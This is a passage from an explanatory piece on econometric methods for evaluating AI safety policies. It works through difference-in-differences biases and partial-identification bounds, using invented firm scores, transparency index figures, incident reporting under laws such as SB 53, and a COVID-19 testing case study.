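| What firms act on | What must be true of their scores without the policy |
|---|---|
| Chance alone | Nothing further |
| Fixed traits, such as the founders' attitude to risk | Firms with different traits would have the same average change |
| Their own past scores | On average, a firm that is ahead or behind would stay ahead or behind by the same amount |
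| Expected gains and costs | The average change is unrelated to those gains and costs |
| Anything at all, including future shocks | Every firm would change by exactly the same amount |

The last row is what Ghanem and colleagues call a "no-free-lunch" result. An evaluator who won't rule out any reason for adopting has to assume that nothing ever moves one firm's score relative to another's. The evaluator can check this assumption, unlike parallel trends itself, because the comparison firms' changes are all observable. It fails for the transparency scores discussed earlier, because the two companies that did not sign the EU's Code of Practice, AI21 Labs and Meta, lost 9 and 29 points respectively between 2024 and 2025.

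With more than two waves, the condition has to hold from each wave to the next. Who makes the decision also matters. A company's leaders decide whether to adopt a voluntary policy, but legislators decide which companies a law covers and when it starts. Legislators may respond to things that no single company would, such as public alarm or the state budget. Ghanem and colleagues cite a survey in which American governors said they considered fiscal reasons, health outcomes and insurance coverage in expanding Medicaid.

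### Rising scores and cheap compliance

Suppose Middle firms had hired more safety staff before wave 1, and that this would have raised their scores by 9 points between waves 1 and 2 instead of 6. They would have reached 59 without the policy, and they score 69 with it. Comparing them with Never firms gives

(69 − 50) − (56 − 50) = 13

The policy added 10 points and the staff added the other 3, but the formula counts all 13 as the policy's effect. This error occurs even though the size of the safety team was fixed by wave 1 and both groups had the same score then. Fixed traits bias the estimate unless they affect only the level of a firm's score and not its growth.

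Firms may also adopt early because compliance is cheap for them. Whether this biases the estimate depends on why it is cheap. A company with a large legal department can write a safety policy at little extra cost, and this causes no bias if the lawyers don't affect how fast its models become safer. But compliance is probably cheapest for a company that was already about to do most of what the policy requires. Its score would have risen quickly without the policy, so the estimate is too high.

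The policy may also have a smaller effect on that kind of company. Say Middle firms had already scheduled a testing program that would have raised their score from 50 to 59 without the policy, and the policy requires much the same tests. They score 66 in wave 2, as in the original example. The estimate is still 10, but the true effect is 66 − 59 = 7. The observed scores are identical in the two cases, so an evaluator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as budgets or hiring plans from before the policy.

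The estimate could be biased downward if compliance is easiest for firms whose products have stopped changing. A company that sells an old model with few new features has little to test, and its safety score may also have stopped improving. This seems less likely among frontier developers, who release new models several times a year.

### Adoption after an incident

Companies sometimes adopt safety rules because something has gone wrong. Suppose an incident pushes Middle firms' wave 1 score down to 45, which is 5 points below normal, and they respond by adopting the policy. The incident has no lasting influence, so they would have scored 56 in wave 2 regardless. With the policy they score 66, and the estimate is

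(66 − 45) − (56 − 50) = 15

The extra 5 points are Middle's recovery. Labor economists have known about this problem since the 1970s, when Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people's earnings typically fell in the year before they entered a job training program. This didn't surprise him, because the government had told the programs to enroll unemployed workers.

How large the bias is depends on how much of the drop would have lasted:

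| Part of the 5-point drop that would last | Wave 2 score without the policy | Observed wave 2 score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 66 | 15 |
| 60% | 53 | 63 | 12 |
| All | 51 | 61 | 10 |

Only the last row satisfies the condition for firms that act on past scores. Such a series is a martingale, meaning that once the common trend is removed, the best forecast of a firm's next score is its current score. Test scores that depend partly on luck, or on which model was on sale that month, will not behave this way. The bias is negative if firms adopt after an unusually good result. For example, middle firms that adopted after a lucky score of 55 would appear to gain only (66 − 55) − 6 = 5 points.

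Selection on past outcomes violates parallel trends most severely when the outcome is binary. Marx, Tamer and Tang (2023) show in *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* that if a policy applies to exactly those units that had the bad outcome in the previous period, parallel trends holds only if no unit's outcome would ever change without the policy. Suppose every AI company has an 80% chance of avoiding a serious incident in any year, and a regulator audits the companies that had an incident last year. If the audits have no effect, the share of companies without an incident rises from 0 to 80% among those audited and falls from 100% to 80% among the rest. Difference-in-differences would still estimate an effect of 80 − (−20) = 100 percentage points.

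A different formula can remove the bias in the incident example. The evaluator estimates how much of a difference in wave 1 scores usually lasts, writes this share as θ, and subtracts only that share of the wave 1 gap:

Effect = (E[Y₂ | D = 1] − E[Y₂ | D = 0]) − θ × (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₁ | D = 0])

When 60% of the drop lasts, this gives (63 − 56) − 0.6 × (45 − 50) = 10, which is correct. When θ = 1, the formula reduces to ordinary difference-in-differences.

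This adjustment introduces an error if adopters' low scores are permanent. Suppose that without the policy, Middle firms would always score 5 points below Never firms, going from 45 to 51. With the policy, they reach 61. Ordinary difference-in-differences correctly gives an effect of 10. An evaluator who had estimated θ = 0.6 from other firms' temporary ups and downs would get (61 − 56) + 3 = 8. The choice between the two formulas therefore depends on whether the low score was temporary or permanent, and an evaluator with only one wave before adoption can't tell which from the scores. A score from before the incident would help, if one exists.

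### Expected gains, learning and waiting

A company may adopt a policy because it expects to benefit more than its rivals would, but this does not cause bias by itself. If the policy would add 10 points at Middle firms and 2 at Never firms, and both groups would have gained 6 without it, the estimate for Middle is still 10.

The estimate is biased when a firm's expected gain from the policy is related to how its score would have changed without it. Middle firms might know that their next model will be harder to control, and that without new safeguards their wave 2 score would be 52 instead of 56. They have more to gain from a safety policy than firms with no such model coming, so they adopt one. With the policy they score 62, and the estimate is (62 − 50) − 6 = 6, which is 4 points below the true effect of 10. A policy that companies adopt to prepare for dangerous models will therefore tend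 to look less effective than it is.

Marx and colleagues model decision-makers who choose whether to adopt in each of two periods, weigh outcomes against costs, and care about the future. In this model, neither planning ahead nor costs that change over time violate parallel trends, though both might seem to. Whether parallel trends holds depends on whether decision-makers learn something between the periods that changes their minds, and on what that information is about.

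A company can learn about a policy without violating parallel trends. It might apply a new testing rule to one product, like the results and extend the rule to the rest. In the model, parallel trends survives this as long as the company learns nothing about how it would have fared without the rule. The assumption is harder to defend when a company learns how it fares without the policy. Suppose it watches its AI models misbehave for a year, concludes that its safeguards are worse than it thought, and then adopts a policy. The company has in effect selected itself on a past outcome, and to the extent that the bad year was bad luck, the bias is the same as after an incident. Marx and colleagues find that parallel trends holds in their main example of such learning only if the learning never changes a decision, or if the firms whose decisions it changes would have had exactly the same outcome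 in both periods.

Policies that are hard to withdraw give companies a reason to wait. A company that has publicly promised to halt development under certain conditions will face consequences for breaking the promise, so it may hold off until it knows more. In the model, waiting doesn't violate parallel trends if the company's initial information already includes everything useful about its future outcomes and doesn't predict the trend. If the company waits to see its own results, parallel trends generally fails.

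In the model, parallel trends is least plausible when decision-makers know their current outcomes both with and without the policy and pick the better one. For a yes-or-no outcome, it then requires that the average outcome without the policy never changes, and that everyone who ever goes without the policy would have had the good outcome without it in both periods. AI developers surely don't know this much about their own systems, but the result shows that parallel trends is hard to reconcile with well-informed choice.

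### Firms under the policy from the start

Ghanem and colleagues assume that nobody is under the policy in the first period, so their theorem does not cover Early firms. Marx and colleagues allow for such firms and split parallel trends into two parts. The first is that firms under the policy at the start would have had the same average trend without it as firms that weren't. The second is that, among firms with the same initial status, such as Middle and Never, those that change status would have had the same average trend as those that don't.

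An evaluator who estimates the effect on Middle firms by comparing them with Never firms needs only the second part, and only for firms that start outside the policy. The trend that Early firms would have followed without the policy doesn't affect the estimate. Even if their scores would have risen by 15 points a wave, the estimate for Middle firms would still be 10. The first companies' reasons for adopting in 2023 therefore don't matter for a study of companies that adopted in 2025, unless the evaluator uses the 2023 adopters as a comparison group.

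In the learning model, the first part is the safer of the two because firms have seen no results when they make the initial choice, so they cannot yet sort themselves by past outcomes. But the first part alone does not identify the effect on later adopters, and it is safer only if the data start when the decisions start. In a scorecard that begins in 2025, a company counts as "Early" if it adopted at any time before then, and it may have adopted after learning from two years of bad results.

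### Laws that cover every frontier developer

The adoption rules above leave at least some firms outside the policy, but a law can cover every firm in a category at once. Overlap then fails, as it does for SB 53, and more data on the covered companies would not restore it.

Using smaller developers as the comparison group instead can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose the Middle firms are all frontier developers that would have gained 6 points without the policy, and the only uncovered firms left are small ones that gained 4. The estimate is (66 − 50) − 4 = 12, but the true effect is 10. If the small developers were catching up and gained 8, the estimate would be 8. Adjusting for size cannot fix either error, because no uncovered firm is similar in size to the Middle firms.

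Comparing firms just above and just below the threshold reduces the difference in size, though companies may deliberately stay below it. The Illinois audits do not cover some frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so covered and uncovered firms overlap in computing power. But the uncovered firms may be growing faster, so the two groups might not have followed parallel trends without the audits.

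### Preparation before the policy starts

Economists usually write the no-anticipation assumption as the claim that being under the policy in period 2 has no effect on outcomes in period 1. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) points out that this is trivially true, since later events can't cause earlier ones. Researchers worry instead that the decision to introduce the policy changes what people do before the policy starts. The paper gives the example of Pennsylvania, where insurers appear to have changed their premiums after the state applied to expand Medicaid but before the federal government approved it.

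They propose writing P = 1 if there is a plan to introduce the policy and assuming that the plan had no average effect on the earlier outcome of the units it concerned:

E[Y₁(P = 1) | P = 1] = E[Y₁(P = 0) | P = 1]

Separating the plan from the policy also shows that early preparation doesn't always make an estimate wrong. The estimate falls to 6 when Middle firms gain 4 points in wave 1 by preparing early. If these firms would have kept their preparations after a last-moment cancellation by the legislature, they would have scored 60 in wave 2 without the policy. The policy's start therefore added 66 − 60 = 6 points, and the estimate is correct for that effect. It is 4 points too low for the combined effect of the plan and the policy. If the firms would have abandoned their preparations after a cancellation, they would have scored 56, and 6 would be wrong for both effects.

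The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems at the last minute. Comparing scores from before and after the postponement would show whether companies that had prepared kept their new safeguards, which determines what question a later estimate could answer.

Companies with compliance teams probably prepare earliest, because those teams follow bills through the legislature and know what the final text is likely to require. A small developer may first hear of a law when it takes effect. Suppose half of Middle firms have compliance teams and gain the 4 points early, and the other half do nothing until wave 2. The estimate is 6 for the first half, 10 for the second, and 8 overall. An evaluator might conclude that the policy works better at firms without compliance teams, even though it raised every firm's score by 10 points.

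A baseline from before the announcement avoids this, but the right date may differ between firms. OpenAI responded to the Illinois bill on the day the state's House passed it, while other companies may not have reacted until the governor signed it.

### Copying rivals and applying EU rules worldwide

The papers on selection assume that other firms don't affect each firm's outcome. Marx and colleagues explicitly set aside the possibility that decision-makers learn from one another. This is a strong assumption in the AI industry, where companies hire from the same small pool of people and read each other's safety policies.

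If Never firms copy some of Middle's new practices and gain 3 points, they score 59 in wave 2 instead of 56. The estimate then falls from 10 to (66 − 50) − (59 − 50) = 7, even though the policy's effect on Middle firms is still 10 and it has also made Never firms safer. Interference can also push the estimate up. If users who wanted fewer restrictions moved from Middle to Never firms and their demands lowered Never's score by 2 points, the estimate would be (66 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 12.

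Companies that operate internationally may also apply one jurisdiction's rules everywhere, because one safety process is simpler to run than several. An American company that follows the EU's AI Act in all its markets is a poor comparison for European companies. In 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU, so location may not separate companies the Act influences from those it doesn't.

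The 47% figure does not establish that the Act changed anything at those companies, because a company can cite a law without changing its conduct or cite it to describe practices it already had. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so many of the 47% may have been complying with a law that covers them. If so, classifying them as untreated was a mistake, and their citations are not evidence of spillover to firms outside the law. The figure also doesn't measure what share of all non-European companies cite the Act, because its denominator is the companies that do.

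Choosing comparison firms that have less contact with the adopters reduces interference, but such firms tend to be less similar to the adopters. Companies that sell only in one country, hire locally and don't compete with frontier developers are unlikely to copy them, but are also unlikely to have been on the same trend. An evaluator who suspects copying can at least report the estimate as the effect on adopters minus the effect on comparison firms, which is what it measures if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without any policy.

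### Different policies under one name

Companies' voluntary safety policies are not a single treatment, and each company chose when to adopt and what to adopt at the same time.

Suppose half of Middle firms introduce serious testing, which adds 16 points, and the other half publish a document, which adds 4. Difference-in-differences correctly estimates the average effect as 10 points, but no firm experienced a 10-point effect, and a regulator who made either version compulsory would get a different result. If companies with strong policies adopt first and companies with weak ones follow, the effects will also shrink from cohort to cohort, and an evaluator could mistake this for a policy becoming less effective over time.

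Firms also put different amounts of effort into the same written policy. Marx and colleagues model effort as an unobserved choice that affects outcomes with and without the policy. Parallel trends then requires that changes in the benefits of effort be unrelated to adoption. This seems unlikely when the policy makes effort more productive, as a new testing rule would for a company that already had good testers. After a change of management, a company whose leaders take safety more seriously may also adopt a policy and increase its effort at the same time, and its rising score will reflect both.

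Evaluators can reduce the problem by defining the policy narrowly, for instance as a published commitment to have outsiders test every new model before release. But a narrower definition shrinks the group of adopters, which is already small in this industry.

### Which failures covariates can repair

Covariates, the recorded characteristics that an evaluator holds fixed, can repair a failure of parallel trends if they capture why the trends differ. In the safety staff example, suppose some Never firms had safety teams as large as those of the Middle firms in wave 1 and also gained 9 points. Comparing the Middle firms with these Never firms gives (69 − 50) − 9 = 10. Similarly, an evaluator could compare firms that adopted after an incident with firms that had an equally serious incident and didn't adopt.

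Covariates can't do much about adoption based on a company's own forecast of how its next model will behave, because that forecast is usually secret. They also can't create overlap or stop rivals from copying each other. They can help with anticipation only by separating firms that probably prepared from firms that probably didn't, and an evaluator still needs an earlier baseline to estimate what the preparation achieved.

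Holding the right characteristic fixed may not be enough. Ghanem and colleagues show that conditional parallel trends can fail if a recorded characteristic interacts with an unrecorded one. Suppose engineering skill matters more for safety as models get larger, so that each unit of skill adds 3 points in wave 1 and 5 in wave 2. Middle firms have 2 units of skill and Never firms have 1. Between the waves, Middle gains 4 points from skill and Never gains 2, even if the two groups' models are equal in size in each wave. The estimate is therefore 2 points too high, and adjusting for model size will not remove the error.

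One solution is to compare only firms whose model size did not change. This assumes that the value of skill at a given size stays constant, and the result applies only to those firms. Few frontier developers would qualify, since most train larger models every year.

### Estimating the size of the bias

Ghanem and colleagues also offer a way to estimate how large the bias might be. They suppose that, without the policy, a fraction ρ of any difference between firms' scores lasts from one period to the next, and that the rest of each change is a new shock. For firms that act on what they know before adopting, the bias is

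DiD − ATT = (ρ − 1) × (E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₁ | D = 0]) + S

S is the average difference between the two groups' new shocks, and it is zero unless adopters foresaw them. In the incident example, the gap before the policy is 45 − 50 = −5. If 60% of it lasts, the bias is (0.6 − 1) × (−5) = 2, which matches the estimate of 12 above. A large gap makes the estimate sensitive to small errors in ρ, and if there is no gap, the first term is zero for any value of ρ.

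They test the formula on a well-known American job training program, for which a randomized experiment provides the right answer. Difference-in-differences between 185 participants and 15,992 other people puts the effect of training on earnings at $3,621, while the experiment found $1,794. Checking the previous year's trends would probably not have revealed the problem, because the two groups differed by a statistically insignificant $198. But the participants had earned $12,119 less than the others before training. With ρ estimated at 0.60 or 0.70, the formula predicts an upward bias of roughly $1,600 to $4,800, depending on the method and on S, and the actual error was $1,827. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education halved the gap in earlier earnings and reduced the error to $642.

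Their second case is Medicaid, where expansion states had 53.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 working-age adults than other states before expanding. If a tenth of that gap would have closed without expansion, the first term of the bias is 5.4 deaths, twice the size of the estimated effect of −2.6. Adjusting for income, unemployment and other characteristics reduces the gap to 3.5, and if a tenth of that would have closed, the term is 0.35 deaths.

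None of this can be done for Early firms, because the formula uses the gap between adopters and other firms before the policy, which was not measured. If Early firms had led Never firms by 10 points in an unmeasured wave 0 and ρ were 0.7, the first term of the bias would be −0.3 × 10 = −3. An evaluator who used the 20-point gap from wave 1 instead would get −6, because the policy caused half of that gap. Evaluators can estimate persistence from the comparison firms alone, but they still need the pre-policy gap to calculate this term.

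The transparency scores do include a baseline gap. In 2024, the companies that later signed the EU's Code were 15.6 points behind the others. If only 60% of that gap would have lasted (ρ = 0.6), 6.3 points of the 16.6-point difference-in-differences estimate in their favor would be ordinary catching up. There are too few published scores to establish ρ, however. Regressing the nine companies' 2025 scores on their 2024 scores gives a ρ of 1.2, which implies a bias of about −3. Leaving out IBM lowers ρ to 0.7 and changes the bias to about +5. The index also changed between the two years, which makes either value of ρ hard to interpret as persistence.

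### Adoption rules, biases and remedies

The table gives each case's estimate of the effect on Middle firms in wave 2. The actual effect is 10 points unless the table gives another figure. If an evaluator can't find a convincing remedy, reporting bounds on the effect may be more honest than reporting a single number.

| Why or how firms adopt | Assumption that fails | Estimate and direction of bias | Possible remedy |
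|---|---|---|---|
| Stable differences in level only | None | 10, no bias | None needed |
| Safety staff were already raising scores | Parallel trends | 13, too high | Compare firms with similar safety staff before the policy |
| Compliance is cheap because the work was already planned | Parallel trends | 10 when the true effect is 7, too high | Budgets and hiring plans from before the policy |
| An incident temporarily lowered scores | Parallel trends | 15, too high | An older baseline, or adjustment for past scores |
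| An unusually good result encouraged adoption | Parallel trends | 5, too low | The same |
| A riskier model was on the way | Parallel trends | 6, too low | Adoption dates that companies did not choose, such as random ones |
| A law covers all frontier developers | Overlap | 12 or 8, either direction | Firms near the threshold, if they did not manipulate their position |
| Firms with compliance teams prepare early | No anticipation | 8 on average, too low | A baseline from before the announcement |
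| Rivals copy the adopters | No interference | 7, too low | Comparison firms with less contact with adopters |
| Unwanted users move to rivals | No interference | 12, too high | The same |
| Firms adopt different versions | A single, well-defined policy | 10 on average, but 16 or 4 for each version | A narrower definition of the policy |

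## Bounds on the effect when assumptions cannot be tested

In wave 1 of the invented example, Early firms lead Never firms by 20 points. To estimate the policy's effect from that lead, an evaluator has to assume how large the lead would have been without the policy, since nobody measured it. Assuming no lead gives an effect of 20 points, and assuming a 10-point lead gives an effect of 10. The evaluator may have no good reason to choose either number but may be fairly confident that the lead would have been between 0 and 15 points. The effect would then be between 20 − 15 = 5 and 20 − 0 = 20 points.

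Econometricians call this approach partial identification. The evaluator replaces an exact assumption with a range and reports every effect that the range allows. If *b* is the bias in an estimate, and the evaluator is willing to assume only that *b* lies between a low value L and a high value H, then

estimate − H ≤ effect ≤ estimate − L

The same calculation works for difference-in-differences. Comparing Middle with Late firms between waves 1 and 2 gives an estimate of 10 points. If the two groups' gains without the policy would have differed by at most 3 points in either direction, the effect on Middle firms is between 7 and 13 points.

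The bounds widen when several assumptions are in doubt. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) covers two of them together. If Middle firms might also have gained up to 4 points in wave 1 by preparing for the policy, the upper bound rises to 17, because early gains make the estimate too low.

These bounds reflect uncertainty about how far ahead the early adopters would have been without the policy, which scoring a thousand more firms after the policy wouldn't resolve. Confidence intervals instead reflect chance, and they usually narrow as the number of firms grows. With few firms, an evaluator has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty.

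### Manski and Pepper's limits on variation

Dozens of studies had failed to settle how laws allowing people to carry handguns affect crime. *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) replaced the usual exact assumptions with limits on how much outcomes may vary over time and between places.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out the three exact assumptions that researchers commonly use. Applied to Middle firms in wave 2, with Late firms as the comparison group, they give very different answers:

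| Exact assumption about Middle's wave 2 score without the policy | Implied score | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| It would have equaled Middle's wave 1 score | 50 | 16 |
| It would have equaled Late's wave 2 score | 46 | 20 |
| It would have risen from wave 1 by as much as Late's did | 56 | 10 |

Writing *m* for the missing score, the bounded versions are

|m − 50| ≤ δ₁  (variation over time)

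|m − 46| ≤ δ₂  (variation between groups)

|m − 56| ≤ δ₃  (variation in trends)

The evaluator chooses each δ. Setting all three to zero would make the assumptions contradict each other here, and setting one to infinity drops that assumption. Limits of 8, 12 and 3 require *m* to be in the ranges 42 to 58, 34 to 58, and 53 to 59, respectively. Only scores from 53 to 58 are in all three ranges, so the effect is between 8 and 13.

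Combining assumptions can also reveal that they conflict. If the evaluator had set δ₁ to 2, *m* would have to lie between 48 and 52, and no score in that range satisfies the limit on trends. Dominitz and Manski conclude that at least one assumption must then be wrong, though the data don't show which.

For Early firms, only the limit on variation between groups can be used, because the first and third limits require a score from before adoption, which Early firms lack. If Early's wave 1 score without the policy would have been within 15 points of Never's 50, the effect is between 5 and 35 points. The narrower range of 5 to 20 also assumes that Early firms would not have scored below Never firms without the policy.

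Manski and Pepper studied Virginia, which passed its handgun law in 1989, using Maryland and Illinois for comparison. Under the limits they considered reasonable, the law increased some crimes and reduced others. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) reexamines the Virginia and Maryland data. Maryland's murder rates seemed a plausible guide to what would have happened in Virginia without the law, but assault rates in the two states had moved very differently. A limit that is reasonable for one outcome may therefore be much too tight for another. An evaluator of AI policies should probably allow more variation in incident counts than in whether companies publish safety documents.

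### Rambachan and Roth's sensitivity analysis

Someone has to decide how large δ should be. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed using the past as a guide in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). If two groups' trends differed by some amount before the policy, the analyst assumes that the difference afterward would have been no more than M times the largest earlier one:

|violation after the policy| ≤ M × largest |violation before the policy|

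Suppose Late firms had gained 9 points between waves 1 and 2 and Never firms had gained 6, a past violation of 3 points. If the difference-in-differences estimate for Late firms in wave 3 is 10, then M = 1 gives an effect between 7 and 13, and M = 2 gives one between 4 and 16. The range includes zero only when M is at least 3.3. Analysts often report this breakdown value so that readers can judge whether a violation more than three times as large as the past one is plausible. The limit applies to each new period, so the range widens the longer the policy runs.

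Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for trends that diverge steadily. The analyst assumes that the difference in trends will continue but may change by a limited amount from one period to the next. If the 3-point difference can change by at most 2 points, the bias in wave 3 is between 1 and 5 points, and the effect is between 5 and 9 points.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has enough past scores for a rough version of the first method. Among the six companies with scores for all three years, the difference-in-differences between the four that later signed the EU's Code of Practice and the other two was −15 points in the first year and 12.25 in the second. With M = 1, the effect of signing is between about −3 and 27 points. This range includes zero, as we would expect if the Code had not yet influenced the scores. But the past violation is a poor guide to the size of the later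 one, because the index changed so much in 2025.

Without earlier periods, researchers cannot set the limit as a multiple of a past violation. Middle firms have one score from before they adopted and Early firms have none, so for both groups the limit has to come from outside evidence. One source is how much changes in outcomes differ among firms that never adopted a policy. For instance, the changes in the two non-signatories' transparency scores differed by 20 points in a single year, so a limit of 3 points would be hard to defend for that index.

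An evaluator who finds no such evidence can still report the breakdown value in points. The policy's effect on Early firms is positive unless they would have led Never firms by 20 points or more without it. People who know the industry can debate whether such a lead is believable. Choosing the limits before calculating the effect helps, because an evaluator who has already seen the result can easily find reasons for a range that excludes zero.

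### The direction of selection

Evaluators often know the direction of selection better than its size, and the direction is enough to bound the effect on one side without a baseline. If a regulator imposed a rule on the firms with the worst records, those firms would probably have scored lower than others without it. If so, their lead over other firms after the rule is a lower bound on its effect. If the industry's most careful firms adopted a voluntary code, their lead is an upper bound. If Early firms would have been at least as safe as Never firms without the policy, its effect on them is at most 20 points. If the policy also did no harm, the effect is between 0 and 20 points.

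Marx and colleagues derive a range with two ends for firms that adopt after learning from bad results. They make two assumptions about what would have happened without the policy. Adopters' later scores would have been no higher than non-adopters', because a bad result is partly a sign of lasting weakness. Adopters' scores would also have improved by at least as much, because a bad result is partly bad luck. Together these give

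gap after the policy ≤ effect ≤ difference-in-differences

In the earlier incident example, Middle firms adopt the policy after a 5-point drop in their score, and the evaluator doesn't know how much of the drop would have lasted.

| Part of the drop that would last | Gap after the policy | Difference-in-differences | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 60% | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| All | 5 | 10 | 10 |

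The range contains the true effect in every row, while an evaluator who picked either formula alone would sometimes be wrong by 5 points.

The upper end requires a baseline, so if firms were already covered when measurement began, an evaluator would have only the lower end. The assumptions also come from a simple model of yes-or-no outcomes, and Marx and colleagues derive both inequalities only for decision-makers whose choice depends on the result they saw. Extending the inequalities to every adopter requires further assumptions. If some Middle firms adopted because their leaders were unusually careful, those firms' scores without the policy might have been higher than those of Never firms, and the lower end could be too high.

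### Groups whose effect is known or limited

Sometimes the evaluator knows little about the firms of interest but can put bounds on the policy's effect on another group. Under parallel trends, the 6-point estimate from comparing Middle with Early firms is the effect on Middle firms minus the growth in the effect on Early firms. If the evaluator can argue that this growth was between 0 and 5 points, then the effect on Middle firms is between 6 and 11 points. This approach is useful when every firm in an industry has adopted the policy.

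A similar calculation is possible when a law covers everyone on the same day. Shahn and Hatfield also show that comparing two newly covered groups gives the difference between the law's effects on them. Suppose a law places fewer duties on small developers, and large developers then improve by 7 points more than small ones. If the law added between 0 and 3 points for small developers, it added between 7 and 10 for large developers.

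Both calculations use two waves of scores. With only one wave, the second group can be products that the policy hardly affects, which serve the same purpose as a negative-control outcome. Suppose the policy covers only each firm's largest models. Early firms' large models score 20 points higher than Never firms' large models, and their small models score 10 points higher than Never firms' small models. If the policy cannot affect small models and selection is equally large for both kinds of model, subtracting the small-model gap from the large-model gap gives an effect of 10 points.

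A company that builds a better testing process will probably use it on small models too. If this raised the small models' scores by 0 to 3 points, selection accounts for 7 to 10 points of these companies' lead, and the effect on large models is 10 to 13 points. Both bounds on the effect would be too high if careful companies took more care with their largest models even without a policy.

### Incident reports that a law creates

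A law that requires companies to report incidents changes both the number of incidents, if it works, and the share of them that anyone hears about. In symbols,

reports = incidents × probability that a company reports an incident

Suppose companies covered by a law report 20 incidents in a year, and companies outside it with similar models and numbers of users report 8. Taken at face value, the law is associated with 12 more incidents. But if covered companies report between 60% and 100% of their incidents, and the others between 20% and 40%, then covered companies had between 20 and about 33 incidents, and the others had between 20 and 40. The law could therefore be associated with anything from 20 fewer incidents to about 13 more.

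| Companies | Reports | Share reported | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 20 | 60–100% | 20 to 33 |
| Not covered | 8 | 20–40% | 20 to 40 |

The covered companies could have had anywhere from 20 fewer incidents than the others (20 − 40) to about 13 more (33 − 20), so we can't tell from the reports alone which group is safer.

This range bounds only the difference between the groups. To bound the law's effect, the evaluator must also assume something about how the groups would have compared without the law. If covered companies would have had between 0 and 5 more incidents than the others, the law's effect is between 25 fewer incidents and 13 more.

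Nobody can do this calculation for California's SB 53 yet, because the state does not appear to have released any counts of incident reports ahead of its first annual summary. The summary won't be enough, because companies the law doesn't cover have no duty to report to the state. An evaluator would need to find their incidents in sources such as news reports or voluntary disclosures, and would need evidence on what share of incidents those sources miss.

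### COVID-19 cases and testing in Tennessee

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in early 2020, when they could confirm a case of COVID-19 only if the person took a test. *Evaluating Policies Early in a Pandemic* (Callaway and Li, 2021) studies Tennessee's decision in April 2020 to offer free tests to anyone, with or without symptoms. More testing finds more cases, so confirmed cases could have risen even if the policy was reducing infections.

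The first step was to bound the number of people infected in Tennessee. About 3% of Tennesseans had taken a test, and about 0.2% had tested positive. With no assumption about the other 97%, almost any infection rate was possible. Assuming that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people lowered the upper limit to about 8%. This assumption is mild because people with symptoms were more likely to get tested.

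To evaluate the policy, they matched 77 Tennessee counties with counties in Alabama that had similar populations, testing, confirmed cases and declines in trips to work before the policy. The effect on infections then has two parts:

effect = (c₁ − c₀) + (u₁ − u₀)

Here *c* is infections among tested people, adjusted for tests that miss an infection, and *u* is infections among untested people. The subscript is 1 with the policy and 0 without it. The evaluator can calculate *c₁* directly and estimate *c₀* from the matched counties, but can only put limits on *u₁* and *u₀*. With only the assumption about untested people, the range of effects included zero in every county.

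Callaway and Li narrowed the bounds by assuming that the policy did not increase the number of infected people who went untested. Then *u₁ − u₀* is at most zero, so the change in *c* alone is an upper limit on the effect. This assumption would be justified if the policy did not make testing less available, did not raise infections among the people who remained untested, and the people it newly brought in for testing were at least as likely to be infected as those who stayed away.

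The results fit the pattern that makes this approach most informative. By May 8, Tennessee counties had 50% fewer confirmed cases than their matches in Alabama, despite doing about 13% more tests. Allowing for missed infections, the policy prevented between 1.12 and 99 infections per 1,000 people, though Callaway and Li consider the upper bound unrealistic. They think the most likely reduction in infections is between 2% and 35%.

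The evidence on testing was weaker than the evidence on cases. Chance alone would quite often produce a difference in testing as large as 13% (p = 0.36), but would much less often produce a fall in confirmed cases as large as the one observed (p = 0.006). The matched counties also exclude Nashville and Memphis, because no Alabama county resembled them closely enough.

The same reasoning applies to incident reports. If covered companies reported fewer incidents than similar uncovered ones, and the law had not increased the number of unreported incidents, the covered companies probably had fewer incidents. A higher number of reports from covered companies would be much less informative. But the assumption about unreported incidents could fail. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company could reduce its reports by investigating less.

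### Wide ranges and decisions

Critics of bounds object that the ranges are often too wide to guide policy. A legislator who learns that a law is associated with anything from 20 fewer incidents to 13 more still can't tell whether to keep it, while an analyst who reports a single number at least gives a usable answer. In Tennessee, the first set of bounds could not establish even the direction of the effect in any county.

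A single number would be usable only because the analyst had made assumptions that removed the uncertainty. The width of the range also helps show which measurement would be most useful. Tennessee had tested more people than Alabama, and its range for a county's infection rate was 6 percentage points wide on average, compared with 13 in Alabama. In the incident example, the range for the difference is 33 incidents wide, of which 20 come from uncertainty about uncovered companies' reporting and 13 from uncertainty about covered companies' reporting.

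| What the evaluator learns about reporting | Difference in incidents, covered minus uncovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | −20 to +13 |
| Covered companies report 90–100% | −20 to +2 |
| Uncovered companies report 20–25% | −20 to +1 |
| Both | −20 to −10 |

Better information about either group is nearly enough to show which one had fewer incidents, and better information about both is enough. An evaluator could estimate a company's reporting rate by collecting incidents that outside researchers or journalists found independently, then calculating the share that the company also reported. This would overstate the rate if companies were more likely to report incidents that outsiders already knew about.

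A range can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose the policy's effect is between 5 and 20 points, and the cost of complying equals the value of an 8-point improvement. If a regulator requires the policy and the effect turns out to be 5, the net loss is 3 points. If the regulator doesn't require it and the effect would have been 20, the regulator misses a net gain of 12 points. The minimax-regret rule, which Dominitz and Manski discuss, chooses the option whose worst mistake is smaller, so the regulator would require the policy. A regulator who looked only at the worst outcome of each option would reject it, because losing 3 points is worse than no change.

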